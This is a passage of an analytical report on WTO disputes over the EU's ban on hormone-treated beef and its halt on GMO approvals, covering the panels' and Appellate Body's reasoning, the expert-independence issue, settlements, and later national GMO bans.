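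In its most important finding, on oestradiol-17β, the committee rejected JECFA's premise that hormones cause tumours only through their hormonal action. It cited evidence that the body oxidises oestradiol into quinones, which react with DNA and can cause mutations. If oestradiol is genotoxic, meaning that it damages DNA, it could start a tumour as well as make an existing one grow, and nobody could name a dose that was certainly safe. The committee said it did not have the data to estimate the size of the risk.

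The committee was most worried about children before puberty. New, very sensitive tests suggested that their bodies make much less oestradiol than scientists had thought, so the residues in a meal would add more relative to what their bodies produce. The committee acknowledged that these methods still needed validation. It also reported that cattle store some oestradiol in their fat in a form that rodents absorb readily when they eat it.

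The EU now also had evidence on misuse, which it had lacked in 1998. Researchers simulated careless treatment of cattle and found that misplaced implants and wrong doses could leave meat with between two and several hundred times as much oestradiol as meat from untreated animals. The committee calculated that a single implantation site that went into the mincer could contaminate tonnes of meat. EU inspectors visited the United States and Canada in 2000 to examine their controls, and the EU compiled data on failures in American inspection.

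The evidence against the other five hormones was much thinner:

| Hormone | The committee's findings by 2002 | Ban from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Oestradiol-17β | Genotoxic; can both start and promote tumours | Permanent |
| Progesterone | No evidence of genotoxicity; no new data on residues in beef | Provisional |
| Testosterone | No evidence of genotoxicity; no new data on residues in beef | Provisional |
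| Zeranol | Very weak effects in tests for genotoxicity; cattle break it down in more complex ways than assumed | Provisional |
| Trenbolone acetate | As for zeranol; also persists in the environment | Provisional |
| MGA | Weak effects, with unexplained results that may come from impurities in the commercial product | Provisional |

The EU adopted its new directive on 22 September 2003. In the preamble, it called both bans necessary to achieve its chosen level of protection (European Union, 2003). The EU described that level to the panel as "no (avoidable) risk", meaning that it would accept no unnecessary increase in people's exposure to genotoxic substances deliberately added to food. CORDIS's *EU bans growth promoting hormones* quoted health commissioner David Byrne as saying that the EU had delivered "a thorough risk assessment".

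The EU had to defend the two bans on different legal grounds. For oestradiol, it claimed to have the risk assessment that Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires. For the other five hormones, it relied on Article 5.7, the exception for provisional measures, which it had declined to use in the first dispute. In keeping with that article, its directive required the Commission to keep seeking information about the five hormones and to review the ban regularly.

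### What the panel's experts disputed

USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* dates the EU's complaint to 8 November 2004. The complaint formally concerned the American and Canadian duties, which the EU said were no longer justified once it had replaced the old ban with a new one. The panel therefore had to assess the new ban to decide whether the EU was right.

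The panel questioned six scientists individually because it did not want a joint text that hid minority views. They disagreed about whether oestradiol damages DNA in living animals or only in cells in a laboratory. Dr Alan Boobis of Imperial College London saw no good evidence of damage in living animals. He thought the cancers in the studies were consistent with hormonal action, which would have a threshold well above any dose a person would get from treated beef. Dr Guttenplan cited a study that had found mutations in the skin of mice, and said the evidence was now much stronger. Dr Cogliano thought neither side had proved its case. In his view, the EU assumed there was no threshold, the United States and Canada assumed there was one, and each read the evidence accordingly.

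Both sides could quote Guttenplan. He wrote that the EU had done "a thorough job" of identifying the potential for harm, but he called the evidence of actual harm weak. He also wrote that the potential for harm might be significant if farmers did not follow good veterinary practice. He thought the oestrogen some children get from treated meat might be within a factor of ten of what their bodies make each day. He suggested measuring oestrogen in the blood of children and older women who had eaten such meat, which could support or refute the EU's argument. At the experts' meeting he agreed with Boobis and a third expert, Dr Jacques Boisseau, that the residues posed no appreciable risk of cancer, though none of them would guarantee that the risk was zero.

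### How the panel reasoned

The panel accepted that the EU had identified the hormone, the food and the possible harms. But it found that the EU had studied the dangers of oestrogens in general and had still not evaluated whether oestradiol residues in the meat of treated cattle could cause those harms. It also found that the evidence in the opinions did not support the committee's conclusions about genotoxicity and cancer. It therefore ruled that the opinions were not a risk assessment and that the permanent ban breached Article 5.1.

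The panel set aside the evidence on misuse. It reasoned that misuse matters only because it raises the amount of hormone in meat, and that the amount was irrelevant because the EU had not evaluated the effects of residues. The Appellate Body thought the panel had to consider how high residues might be before deciding whether the EU had evaluated their danger, because some of the panel's own experts had said that their reassuring conclusions assumed good veterinary practice. In paragraph 542 of the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008), it accused the panel of trying to "rewrite" the Appellate Body's 1998 ruling that a risk assessment may cover misuse.

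### The Appellate Body's steps for reviewing a risk assessment

The panel had mostly sided with the majority of its experts. Where they were too divided for that, it adopted whichever opinion seemed most specific and best supported. The Appellate Body held that this was not a panel's job. The government assesses the risk, and the panel only reviews the assessment. The panel should not ask whether the assessment is correct, but whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it (paragraph 590). Paragraph 591 sets out how a panel should do this:

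1. It identifies the scientific basis of the measure, which may be a minority view.
2. It verifies that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science by the standards of scientists in the field.
3. It checks that the reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the government's evidence gives enough support to its conclusions.
4. It decides whether the results of the assessment "sufficiently warrant" the measure.

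A government's conclusion could pass all these tests and still be wrong. A panel may ask experts for help with each step, but not whether they would have done the assessment the same way or reached the same result. Boobis, for example, believed that oestradiol had a threshold. A panel following these steps would have asked a scientist who shared his view whether the EU's studies could still support the opposite one.

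*Administrative law tools and the mood of the Appellate Body decision* (2008), a commentary on the ruling, compares this guidance to the American law on how courts review government agencies. In a 1951 case, Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court wrote that judges reviewing an agency's findings of fact should respect a certain "mood" as a standard for judgment rather than a set of rigid rules. The comparison is apt because words such as "respected", "coherent" and "sufficiently" leave a panel a good deal of discretion.

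The difference between reviewing a conclusion and judging whether it is correct is also smaller than it sounds. The panel had asked whether the evidence in the EU's opinions supported their conclusions. The Appellate Body conceded in paragraph 603 that this was the proper focus, but objected to how the panel had answered. The panel had summarised its experts at length without discussing the studies that the EU relied on. It had quoted Cogliano's and Guttenplan's more favourable remarks but never explained why they did not help the EU. Another panel could follow every step and still find that experiments on cells and mice do not support a claim about beef, but it would have to explain why the scientists who thought otherwise had not persuaded it.

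The Appellate Body kept the requirement for specific evidence that the EU had failed to meet in 1998, but made it easier to satisfy. A government must still connect the harm it fears to a cause, which here meant evaluating whether eating meat from treated cattle could contribute to the harms the committee had listed. The EU had to show only that the added residues were one contributing factor, and did not have to separate their effect from that of other sources (paragraph 562). It did not have to quantify the risk, and it could extrapolate from animals instead of feeding people a possibly toxic substance, which would be unethical. These clarifications answer much of the complaint, made after the first dispute, that no study could detect a harm so small among so many other causes of cancer.

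### Why the Appellate Body rejected "critical mass"

JECFA had already assessed all five hormones under the provisional ban, including MGA, and Codex had standards for four of them, so scientists had once had enough evidence for a risk assessment. Both sides accepted that evidence can become insufficient as knowledge advances, but they disagreed about how much has to change for that to happen.

The panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence, enough to cast doubt on the basic principles behind what scientists already knew. It applied this test to six supposed gaps in the evidence and found that none met it. Some of its answers were strong. The EU argued, for example, that nobody knew how much of the hormones in food the human body absorbs. But JECFA, lacking data, had assumed that the body absorbs all of them, so better data could hardly make the danger look worse. The new findings about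 children's hormone levels concerned oestradiol, which was not one of the five. The panel also refused to discard JECFA's studies of MGA merely because most of them dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

On appeal, USTR defended the "critical mass" standard. The Appellate Body considered it too inflexible because it could limit provisional measures to the rare occasions when a science changes its basic assumptions. It allowed a government to act provisionally without such a change if new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still permits a sufficiently objective risk assessment. It added that scientific controversy alone is not enough, since a government can often complete a risk assessment while scientists disagree.

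This partly settles whether Article 5.7 covers a government that has many conflicting studies. Such a government can rely on the article only if it shows that the conflict, or the new evidence behind it, prevents a reliable conclusion about the risk.

The panel also held that a country's chosen level of protection does not affect whether evidence is sufficient, because wanting more safety does not change how much scientists know. This is a sensible safeguard against governments that would call any amount of evidence too little. The Appellate Body agreed that the chosen level must not affect the rigour of a risk assessment or determine its result. But it reasoned that a country seeking more protection than an international standard gives may have to research questions that did not need answering to set the standard (paragraph 534). The evidence behind the standard may then be insufficient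 for that country's purposes.

JECFA asked how much of a hormone a person could safely consume every day for life. A government that accepts no avoidable exposure to genotoxic substances also needs to know whether the hormone is genotoxic. Studies designed to find a safe daily dose may not answer that question, although JECFA had considered genotoxicity and found none in progesterone or testosterone.

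### Experts who had worked on the international assessments

Two of the panel's six scientists had helped produce the assessments that the EU was attacking. Boisseau, a former head of the French agency for veterinary medicines, belonged to JECFA from 1987 to 2002, and Boobis from 1997 to 2006. When JECFA re-evaluated the three natural hormones in 1999, Boisseau was chairman and Boobis was one of the two people responsible for the report. In the WTO case, Boisseau answered 59 of the panel's 62 written questions to its experts, and Boobis answered 45. None of the other four answered more than 31.

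The EU objected to both men before the panel appointed them. It also complained that Boobis had received money from drug companies and that Boisseau had told the French Senate that the natural hormones were safe. The Appellate Body upheld the objection about JECFA but dismissed the other two complaints, because nobody had connected the companies to veterinary drugs or hormones and Boisseau had been discussing medical treatment of animals.

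The panel had defended its choice by arguing that scientists routinely review work that contradicts their own, that JECFA's reports express a consensus rather than individual members' opinions, and that people who knew JECFA's assessments well could best explain them. The Appellate Body replied that the panel had asked Boisseau and Boobis not only to explain JECFA's work but also to evaluate an EU assessment that called it inadequate, and they had naturally used JECFA's work as the benchmark. Boisseau wrote that the EU would need data showing that JECFA's acceptable daily intakes were not conservative enough. The argument from consensus was also weak, since Boobis had told the panel that JECFA had reached agreement on every question for the past ten years, so the consensus presumably included its members' own opinions.

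The Appellate Body asked whether there was an objective basis for concluding that the two experts' past role was likely to affect their independence or raised justifiable doubts about it. It did not question either man's ability, and it accepted that experts hold strong views. But it found that such a basis existed, and held in paragraphs 481 and 482 that the panel had denied the EU due process and had failed to assess the matter objectively. The WTO report adds that this error could have been enough to invalidate the panel's findings on the science.

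The ruling was fair to the EU but makes such cases harder to run. Only six of the scientists available to the panel had extensive experience of risk analysis, and at least one government objected to each of them. In a small field, the people who know a substance best are often those who have already assessed it for an international body. A panel can still ask JECFA about its own work, as this one did, and leave the evaluation of a rival assessment to scientists who had no part in either, though it may have to accept advisers with less experience of the substance.

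### No verdict on the ban

The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings on both bans. Little of the panel's work remained, and a blog post written the day after the report came out was titled *Is the bloodbath in Hormones justified?* But the reversal did not mean that the bans were legal. When the Appellate Body overturns a panel, it can decide the question itself if the panel has established enough facts or the parties do not dispute them. Here the panel's analysis had too many flaws and the facts were too contested, so in paragraph 620 the Appellate Body made no finding on whether the oestradiol ban complied with the treaty. It could not settle the legality of the provisional ban either.

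The American and Canadian duties therefore remained lawful. The Appellate Body held that permission to retaliate lasts until the losing government has cured the breach, and that passing a new law does not prove that it has. It told all three governments to take the question to a compliance panel, a procedure the EU could have started itself. There, the EU would have had to explain clearly how its directive corrected the faults found in 1998. No compliance panel ever ruled on the question.

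The EU would have had a reasonable chance of defending the oestradiol ban. Its evidence came from a qualified committee and included research on residues in treated cattle, and at least one of the panel's own experts gave it real support. The evidence was weakest in linking genotoxicity in experiments to harm from eating beef, because that link depended on the assumption that no dose is safe. Cogliano thought the evidence had neither proved nor disproved that assumption. That might be enough for a government that is allowed to rely on minority scientific opinion and tolerates no avoidable risk.

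The provisional ban looks harder to defend. The committee had found no sign of genotoxicity in progesterone or testosterone and only weak signs in the other three hormones, and much of the new research concerned oestradiol. An Article 5.7 ban must also be temporary in substance, and this one has lasted more than twenty years.

### The beef quota

The two sides settled before anyone could test these arguments. In January 2009 the US government announced a new list of European goods for retaliation, including a duty of 300 per cent on Roquefort. In May the EU and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding instead. The EU agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef duty-free, rising to 45,000 tonnes in 2012, provided the cattle had not received growth hormones. The United States agreed to reduce its duties and later to end them, which it did in 2011. Canada reached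 a similar agreement that year.

The EU's evidence had not been enough to get the duties lifted, so it had to offer access to its beef market in exchange. The deal did not depend on whether hormones are dangerous, because the quota covers only beef that the ban had never excluded, and the two governments could have agreed on it in 1999. With the new studies, the EU did avoid a second ruling that its ban had no scientific basis. The studies probably also helped it in the negotiations, since after October 2008 the Americans could no longer be confident of winning a compliance case. Other governments gained more, because they can now defend a health measure under a more lenient test and did not have to pay for the EU's 17 studies.

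The quota itself caused a dispute. As the European Parliament noted, WTO rules required the EU to open it to other countries, and exporters such as Australia and Uruguay took a growing share. American ranchers complained, and in 2016 the US government began considering whether to bring the duties back. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2019), announced an agreement that reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States, phased in over seven years. The total quota and the standards for imported beef stayed the same. The European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement on the Allocation of a Share* (2019) records that members approved the agreement by 457 votes to 140, with 71 abstentions.

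The ban also survived the trade talks of 2025, in which American officials again complained about European barriers to their beef. In a joint statement that August, the EU offered better access for American pork, bison and dairy products, among other foods, but not for beef. It promised to simplify health certificates for pork and dairy, but did not commit to changing its rules on hormones. The Commission then proposed legislation to carry out the deal, which the European Parliament was still considering at the start of 2026. The proposal dealt with tariffs and quotas and did not change the hormone ban.

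## The European halt on GMO approvals

Between October 1998 and May 2004, the EU approved no new genetically modified organisms (GMOs) for sale or planting. Unlike the hormone ban, which was a published law, this halt was not set out in any regulation, and the EU denied having a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in May 2003. In September 2006 a panel found that the EU had applied an unwritten moratorium, which had unlawfully delayed its approval procedures.

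### The approval procedure

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to market a GM crop applied to the authorities of one member state. If they were satisfied, they sent the file to the European Commission, which passed it to the other member states. If nobody objected within 60 days, the first country gave its consent and the company could sell the crop throughout the EU.

If a country did object, the Commission consulted its scientific committee and put a draft decision to a committee of national officials. They voted by qualified majority, which gave larger countries more votes. If they did not approve the draft, the Commission had to send a proposal to the ministers, who had three months to act. If the ministers did nothing, the Commission had to adopt the proposal itself. The procedure therefore led to a decision even when governments were deadlocked, as long as the Commission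 kept sending files to the next stage. GM foods went through a similar procedure under a separate 1997 regulation.

In June 1999, at a meeting of environment ministers, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GMOs and tracing them through the supply chain. The five had 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority. Seven other countries declared that they would authorise no GMO until someone had shown that it did no harm to health or the environment, which, taken literally, is the strong form of precaution.

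The five member states could not stop approvals by themselves, because the Commission had the power to adopt a measure when the ministers were deadlocked. The halt lasted because the Commission did not make full use of that power.

Monsanto's application to market cotton 531, a variety that makes its own insecticide, shows how this worked. Monsanto applied in Spain in 1996. The Spanish authorities supported the application, other countries objected, and in July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on plants gave a favourable opinion. The national officials voted in February 1999 without reaching a qualified majority. The Commission should then have sent a proposal to the ministers. Its departments began consulting each other about a draft that May, a month before the ministers' declarations, but the Commission never sent the proposal. In October 2002 a stricter directive replaced the old one,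 and pending applicants had to update their files. By then the application had been stalled at a political step for more than three years, with the scientific opinion already written. The EU's first written defence in the WTO case, European Communities (2004), still listed the cotton as pending in May 2004.

### How the complainants proved the moratorium

The complainants had no decree to show the panel, so they relied on the ministers' declarations, the Commission's own papers, its members' public references to a moratorium, and the record of applications. According to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law, the EU approved no GM product between October 1998 and May 2003.

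The EU disputed all of this in its written defence. It argued that remarks by politicians and officials did not prove a common decision, that the Americans and Canadians had offered too little evidence of a suspension, and that a government could not challenge a mere pattern of inaction at the WTO. It also went through the applications one by one and attributed each delay to questions about the particular product. It listed fifteen applications for release into the environment as pending and thirteen as withdrawn.

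The EU could show that officials had continued to work on many files. However, the alleged moratorium was on final approvals, and officials could keep asking companies for data without ever completing a procedure. The panel inferred that the lack of approvals had a common cause, because the declarations had announced an intention to block approvals, five countries had the votes to do so, the Commission did not override them, and no application succeeded. WTO (2006), the organisation's summary of the case, reports the panel's finding that the moratorium was in effect from June 1999, when the ministers made their declarations, to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel.

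The denial also weakened the EU's defence, because the EU could hardly justify the halt as a considered response to a danger while saying it had never imposed one. The panel had to infer some of the possible justifications from what the EU had said on other points.

### Why the halt needed no risk assessment

The complainants wanted the panel to treat the moratorium as a health measure under the SPS Agreement. The EU would then have needed a risk assessment covering every GMO it had delayed, and it had no such assessment. Its own scientific committees had given favourable opinions on several of the products.

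The EU's approval law was an SPS measure, since the SPS Agreement covers approval procedures as well as bans. But the panel considered the moratorium only a decision about how to apply that law. The moratorium did not reject any product or impose new conditions on one, and an application might still have been approved. The duty to base measures on a risk assessment therefore did not apply to the moratorium, and the EU won on Articles 5.1, 5.5, 5.6, 2.2 and 2.3.

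Critics found the panel's classification of the halt artificial. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance – Procedure Dichotomy*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that the EU had in effect decided to ban all biotech products from its market, and that the panel treated this decision as a procedural delay. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* similarly argues that the moratorium could count as an application of the approval law and so as part of an SPS measure. It adds that classifying the halt as procedural spared the panel the burdensome task of judging it against the treaty's scientific requirements.

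The critics are right about the commercial effect, since a five-year delay keeps a farmer from selling a crop much as a formal refusal would. But the panel's distinction has some logic. A refusal rests on a judgement about a product, and a tribunal can ask what evidence supports that judgement. During a delay the government has not yet made a judgement, so the tribunal can ask only why the decision is taking so long.

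### Which delays are lawful

Article 8 and Annex C of the SPS Agreement require governments to begin and complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The EC–Biotech panel was the first WTO tribunal to interpret the phrase. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a briefing for the UN's trade and development body, report that the panel took it to mean an "unjustifiable loss of time" and treated the reason for a delay as more important than its length. A government may take the time it reasonably needs to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product meets its requirements, and a panel has to judge each case on its facts.

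The panel considered two general reasons for the halt. The first was that the EU's existing law was inadequate and better rules on labelling and tracing were being prepared. The panel replied that rules not yet adopted were not EU requirements, so the EU could not hold up an application to check compliance with them. If the EU thought labelling or tracing essential, it could have approved products on condition that companies provided them.

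This reply works better for labelling than for tracing. A condition on a seed company's approval would have been hard to enforce on all the traders and mills that later handled the grain, which is why the EU wanted a general law. An approval might also have been hard to reverse in practice once farmers had planted the crop. But a rule that excused delay while a government prepared better legislation would have been easy to abuse, because a government can almost always say it is doing that.

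The other reason was that the science was still developing and caution was needed. The panel accepted that a government may apply a "prudent and precautionary approach" while it examines a product. But it insisted on limits, because otherwise any government could keep waiting for the next study and the exception would "swallow the discipline". It also held that a lack of evidence does not prevent a government from deciding. When the evidence is insufficient, the government can impose a provisional ban under Article 5.7, but it must then seek more evidence and review the ban. Those duties do not apply to a government that leaves an application undecided, so if open-ended delay were lawful, it would be the easiest way to avoid the treaty's scientific requirements.

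The panel thought that a government might be justified in imposing a general moratorium on final approvals if new scientific evidence contradicted what was known and bore directly on every product awaiting approval. The government would have to use the moratorium to assess that evidence. The EU had not pointed to any such evidence in 1999.

The panel then examined 27 product procedures and found undue delay in 24 of them, including the one for cotton 531. One exception was a potato with altered starch, for which the company Amylogene had applied in Sweden. Its application had been pending for more than seven years, about as long as the cotton's, but Oliva and Zarrilli report that the complainants had not sufficiently established that the delays were undue. For the cotton, the complainants could point to a long period in which the Commission had failed to take the next step.

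Officials may therefore spend years on a difficult product if they are asking relevant questions, waiting for the company's answers or examining new findings about it. They are not allowed to stop the review just because a majority is hard to find or the legislature is busy. Oliva and Zarrilli add that the test takes account of circumstances, which matters to developing countries with few trained assessors.

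### What the panel did not decide

The panel did not rule on whether GMOs are safe. It also did not rule on whether the EU's approval law was valid, because the complainants had challenged only the way the EU applied it. A government may still require a company to obtain approval before selling a GM crop, and may assess each crop separately. According to CORDIS, the EU's research news service, the European response was that the United States seemed to expect the whole world to accept any GMO that Americans considered safe.

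The panel also declined to settle the status of the precautionary principle. The EU repeated its argument from the first hormone case that the principle had "by now" become a fully established part of international law. In paragraphs 7.86 to 7.89 of the WTO report, the panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as part of that law. Many treaties and national laws included the principle, but most of them concerned the environment, its definition was still unclear and legal scholars disagreed about its status. Like the Appellate Body eight years earlier, the panel thought it prudent to leave the question open, since it did not need to answer it. It also found that the UN's Biosafety Protocol, a treaty on trade in GMOs, did not apply to the dispute.

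By the time the panel reported, the EU had started approving GMOs again. In May 2004, two days after the date on its written defence, it authorised a GM sweetcorn for food, and in July it authorised NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates weedkiller. The EU argued that any moratorium was over and that the panel had nothing left to decide. The panel still recommended that the EU end the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it existed, reasoning that an unwritten measure could easily return. The ASIL commentary objects that a government might reintroduce almost any measure, so the same reasoning would justify a ruling on every measure already withdrawn. The panel had more reason for concern here, because the EU had repealed nothing and still denied that there had been a moratorium.

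### Settlements and status reports

Nobody appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report in November 2006. The EU had a year to comply, and after a short extension the deadline passed on 11 January 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States reserved its right to retaliate but put off asking for a compliance ruling while the two sides talked. At a meeting in February 2008, the EU reported that it had approved 17 applications since August 2003, seven of them in 2007 (WTO, 2008).

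Canada mainly wanted access for its canola, a type of oilseed rape. The Manitoba Co-operator's *End of EU dispute seen as gain for Canada's canola* reported that the last approval Canada had sought came in March 2009, and Canada settled that July. Argentina settled in March 2010. Both settlements set up regular talks on agricultural biotechnology, and Canadian and European officials were to meet twice a year.

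The United States has not settled, so the EU still reports on its compliance at the WTO's regular dispute meetings. Its report for February 2026 was the 206th addendum to the original report. In EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the EU repeated that its approval system "is not covered" by the ruling, then listed six draft decisions on GM crops. National officials had voted twice on each decision, first in the ordinary committee and then in an appeal committee, and every vote had ended in "no opinion", meaning no qualified majority for or against.

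One of the six drafts renewed the approval of NK603, the maize the EU had authorised during the dispute. Another concerned T25, a maize Austria and Italy had banned at the time. European governments were no closer to agreeing on these crops after more than twenty years.

### Imports and cultivation since the ruling

Deadlock among governments no longer stops import approvals. One of the six drafts was for KWS20-1, a GM sugar beet. The company applied in 2023, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which has assessed GMOs for the EU since the law changed, published its opinion in May 2025. National officials voted in October and November without result. ISAAA's *European Commission Authorizes GM Sugar Beet and Renews GM Maize* (2026) reports that the Commission then approved the beet itself, announcing the decision on 27 February 2026. The process took about three years, whereas cotton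 531 had waited more than seven without an answer.

The European Parliament had objected to the beet, as it usually does. It passed 36 resolutions against GMO authorisations in its 2014–2019 term and 38 in the next (European Parliament, 2025). These resolutions do not bind the Commission. Parliament also asked the Commission to reform the approval procedure, because the Commission regularly approves products without the support of a majority of governments. This is a reasonable democratic complaint, but requiring a majority for every approval could bring back the conditions of 1999.

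It is hard to show that the WTO ruling caused the change. The EU resumed approvals two years before the panel reported, soon after the labelling and tracing rules that the five countries had demanded came into force. The 2003 complaint probably added some pressure, and the approvals Canada wanted came through while it could still threaten retaliation. But the backlog grew after the ruling. When Canada settled, the American industry lobby BIO (2009) counted 70 products awaiting approval, up from 40 a year earlier, and called the European system "broken". *GMO authorisation in the EU* (Meunier 2014) describes a complaint that three European trade associations made to the EU's Ombudsman in October 2014 about delays to twenty applications. In 2016 the Ombudsman found that the delays were maladministration. The figures come mostly from an industry that wants faster approvals, but the Ombudsman's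 finding supports its complaint that slow handling continued long after the panel had ruled against it.

The ruling changed even less for European farmers. The Commission approved Amylogene's potato for cultivation in 2010, fourteen years after the application, but its owner, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later. The only GM crop that farmers in the EU may now grow is MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt.

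A directive of March 2015 made this position easier to maintain. It lets a member state ban the cultivation of an approved GMO on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, provided the ban does not conflict with EFSA's assessment of environmental risk. Nineteen of the then 28 member states used it that year to exclude GM maize from all or part of their territory. Supporters hoped that governments able to ban cultivation at home would stop blocking EU-wide approvals, but the votes of 2025 and 2026 suggest that most did not change their position. A country that cites land use does not claim that the crop is dangerous, so the SPS Agreement might not apply to its ban, though no trade tribunal has ruled on this. The Commission also proposed letting countries refuse imported GM food and feed on similar grounds, which would have affected far more trade, but Parliament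 rejected the proposal in October 2015.

The EU has since moved to relax its rules for plants made by gene editing, which alters a plant's own DNA and need not add genes from another species. The Commission proposed this in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a text. It exempts edited plants from the GMO procedure only if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The main pressure for the change came from inside Europe. Genetic Literacy Project's *Farmers and seed producers welcome science-based reform to EU gene editing rules* (2023) reports support from the European seed industry and from an organic farmer who chaired the seed group of the main farmers' association. Opponents include Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering. In *Risks of NGT plants underestimated* (2026), it accuses EFSA of ignoring studies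 that point to harm to pollinators, food webs and soil organisms.

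## National bans on GMOs already approved

In the same case, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged nine bans that individual member states had placed on GM crops approved for the whole EU. The panel had treated the EU-wide moratorium as a delay, which needed no risk assessment. It could not treat the national bans that way, because each was a published decision to exclude a particular product. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties and court decisions, none of the nine bans was based on a risk assessment, so all nine breached Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement and, by implication, Article 2.2.

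The EU's own scientific committees had assessed these crops and found no danger, but its trade lawyers had to defend six governments that disagreed.

### Six governments and nine bans

EU law calls a national ban on an approved GMO a safeguard measure. According to Chen (2010), in *An Analysis of the WTO Panel Ruling on GMO Dispute*, a government could provisionally ban an approved product if it had detailed grounds, based on new or additional information, for thinking that the product endangered health or the environment. It had to notify the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission then had to bring about an EU-wide decision that would either change the approval or end the ban.

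| Country | Product banned | What the modification does |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Bt-176 maize | Makes its own insecticide; also carries a gene for antibiotic resistance |
| Austria | MON 810 maize | Makes its own insecticide |
| Austria | T25 maize | Tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate |
| France | MS1/RF1 oilseed rape | Tolerates glufosinate |
| France | Topas 19/2 oilseed rape | Tolerates glufosinate |
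| Germany | Bt-176 maize | As above |
| Greece | Topas 19/2 oilseed rape | As above |
| Italy | Four maizes in food: Bt-11, MON 809, MON 810 and T25 | Insecticide in the first three, glufosinate tolerance in T25 |
| Luxembourg | Bt-176 maize | As above |

The governments' fears varied with the crop. Weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape might pass that tolerance to its wild relatives in Europe. Maize that makes an insecticide might kill harmless insects or cause pests to evolve resistance to it. The antibiotic-resistance gene that plant breeders had used as a marker in Bt-176 maize might spread to bacteria that cause disease.

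Each government sent the Commission documents to support its ban, and the Commission passed them to the EU's scientific committees. Every time, the committee replied that the documents gave no reason to consider the product a risk. The Commission should then have acted to end the bans or change the approvals. When the WTO set up its panel in August 2003, more than six years after Austria and Luxembourg adopted the first bans, the EU had not decided on any of the nine bans.

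### Austria's case against T25

T25 maize contains a bacterial gene for an enzyme that inactivates the herbicide glufosinate, so a farmer can spray a field and kill the weeds but not the maize. The EU approved it in 1998, and Austria banned it in April 2000. According to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, Austria objected that nobody had examined the maize under realistic conditions of glufosinate use and that there was no plan to monitor its effects. Most of the evidence Austria sent was a study of how to keep environmentally sensitive areas free of GMOs.

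The panel first had to decide whether the SPS Agreement covered the ban, which depended on the ban's purpose. It identified four concerns in Austria's papers: pollen reaching neighbouring fields, long-term effects on sensitive areas, toxicity and allergies, and antibiotic resistance. The concern about pollen was mainly commercial, since farmers whose maize crossed with T25 might no longer be able to sell it as GM-free. The panel found that the agreement covered even this concern, because it counted GM plants that grow where nobody wants them as "pests" and the farmers' lost income as "other damage" from pests.

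Chen points out that a dictionary defines a pest as an insect or animal that destroys plants, but accepts that a treaty's meaning can change with technology. Reading "pest" broadly made Austria's position harder to defend, because a complaint about market prices now had to meet a scientific standard.

The panel then looked for a risk assessment among Austria's documents. In a 1998 case about Australian restrictions on imported salmon, the Appellate Body had held that a government assessing pests or diseases must evaluate how likely a problem is, not just show that it could happen. For food, the government need only evaluate the potential for harm.

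Austria's statement of reasons described possible long-term effects of spraying and possible spread of pollen, but did not estimate how likely either was. In the study of sensitive areas, the researcher Hoppichler also described possibilities, and conceded in places that nobody could work out the probabilities. A third document, a March 2003 report on toxicity and allergies, reviewed the procedures regulators use to assess GM products but did not evaluate whether eating T25 could make anyone ill. Austria had supplied no document on antibiotic resistance.

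### Laboratory studies of insects

Austria had more substantial scientific evidence for its ban on MON 810. Howse and Horn (2009) reproduce the panel's discussion of three experiments. In the first, Losey found that pollen from a different variety of insecticidal maize harmed monarch butterfly caterpillars that ate it. In the second, Hilbeck and colleagues fed green lacewings, which eat crop pests, a liquid diet containing the insecticide. In the third, they fed lacewings prey that had eaten insecticidal maize, and more of the lacewings died than in a comparison group.

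Hilbeck's team warned in both papers that nobody could yet draw conclusions about what would happen in a field. The panel accepted that their work might be relevant to a risk assessment, but held that none of the three studies was itself a risk assessment. To turn them into one, Austria would have had to estimate, for example, how much of a lacewing's prey comes from maize plants and how much insecticide that prey contains. It might also have compared the insect deaths with those from the chemical sprays farmers would otherwise use.

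Austria had also written that the available data did not allow a conclusive assessment of whether some insects would become resistant. The panel correctly took this as confirmation that Austria had not assessed the risk. But the same statement could have helped Austria under Article 5.7, which applies when there is too little evidence for an assessment.

To defend a ban on Bt-176, the EU cited a study with a similar weakness by the Öko-Institut, a German research institute. The study said that antibiotic-resistance genes in farming and food created an additional path for resistance to develop. It called this risk "not negligible" and recommended that breeders stop using such genes. But it devoted only a few paragraphs to GM plants and did not evaluate how likely the genes were to spread disease.

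### Relying on the EU's own assessments

Under the first hormone ruling, a government may base its measure on someone else's risk assessment. The EU therefore argued that Austria could rely on the two assessments made before T25 was approved, one by the national authority that first handled the application and one by the EU's scientific committee on plants. The panel agreed that both were risk assessments. But the two bodies had found no evidence that T25 was more dangerous than ordinary maize, and the panel saw no rational relationship between that finding and a complete ban.

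The EU replied that Austria had acted on a minority scientific opinion, which the Appellate Body had allowed in the hormone case. The panel thought the Appellate Body had meant an assessment that set out both the mainstream view and a dissenting one, whereas the assessments of T25 contained a single view. The panel's scientific advisers also did not support the idea that the maize posed a life-threatening or imminent danger. A government that disagreed with an existing assessment could still use parts of it, but it would have to explain by reference to that assessment how and why it judged the risk differently, and supply its own revised assessment.

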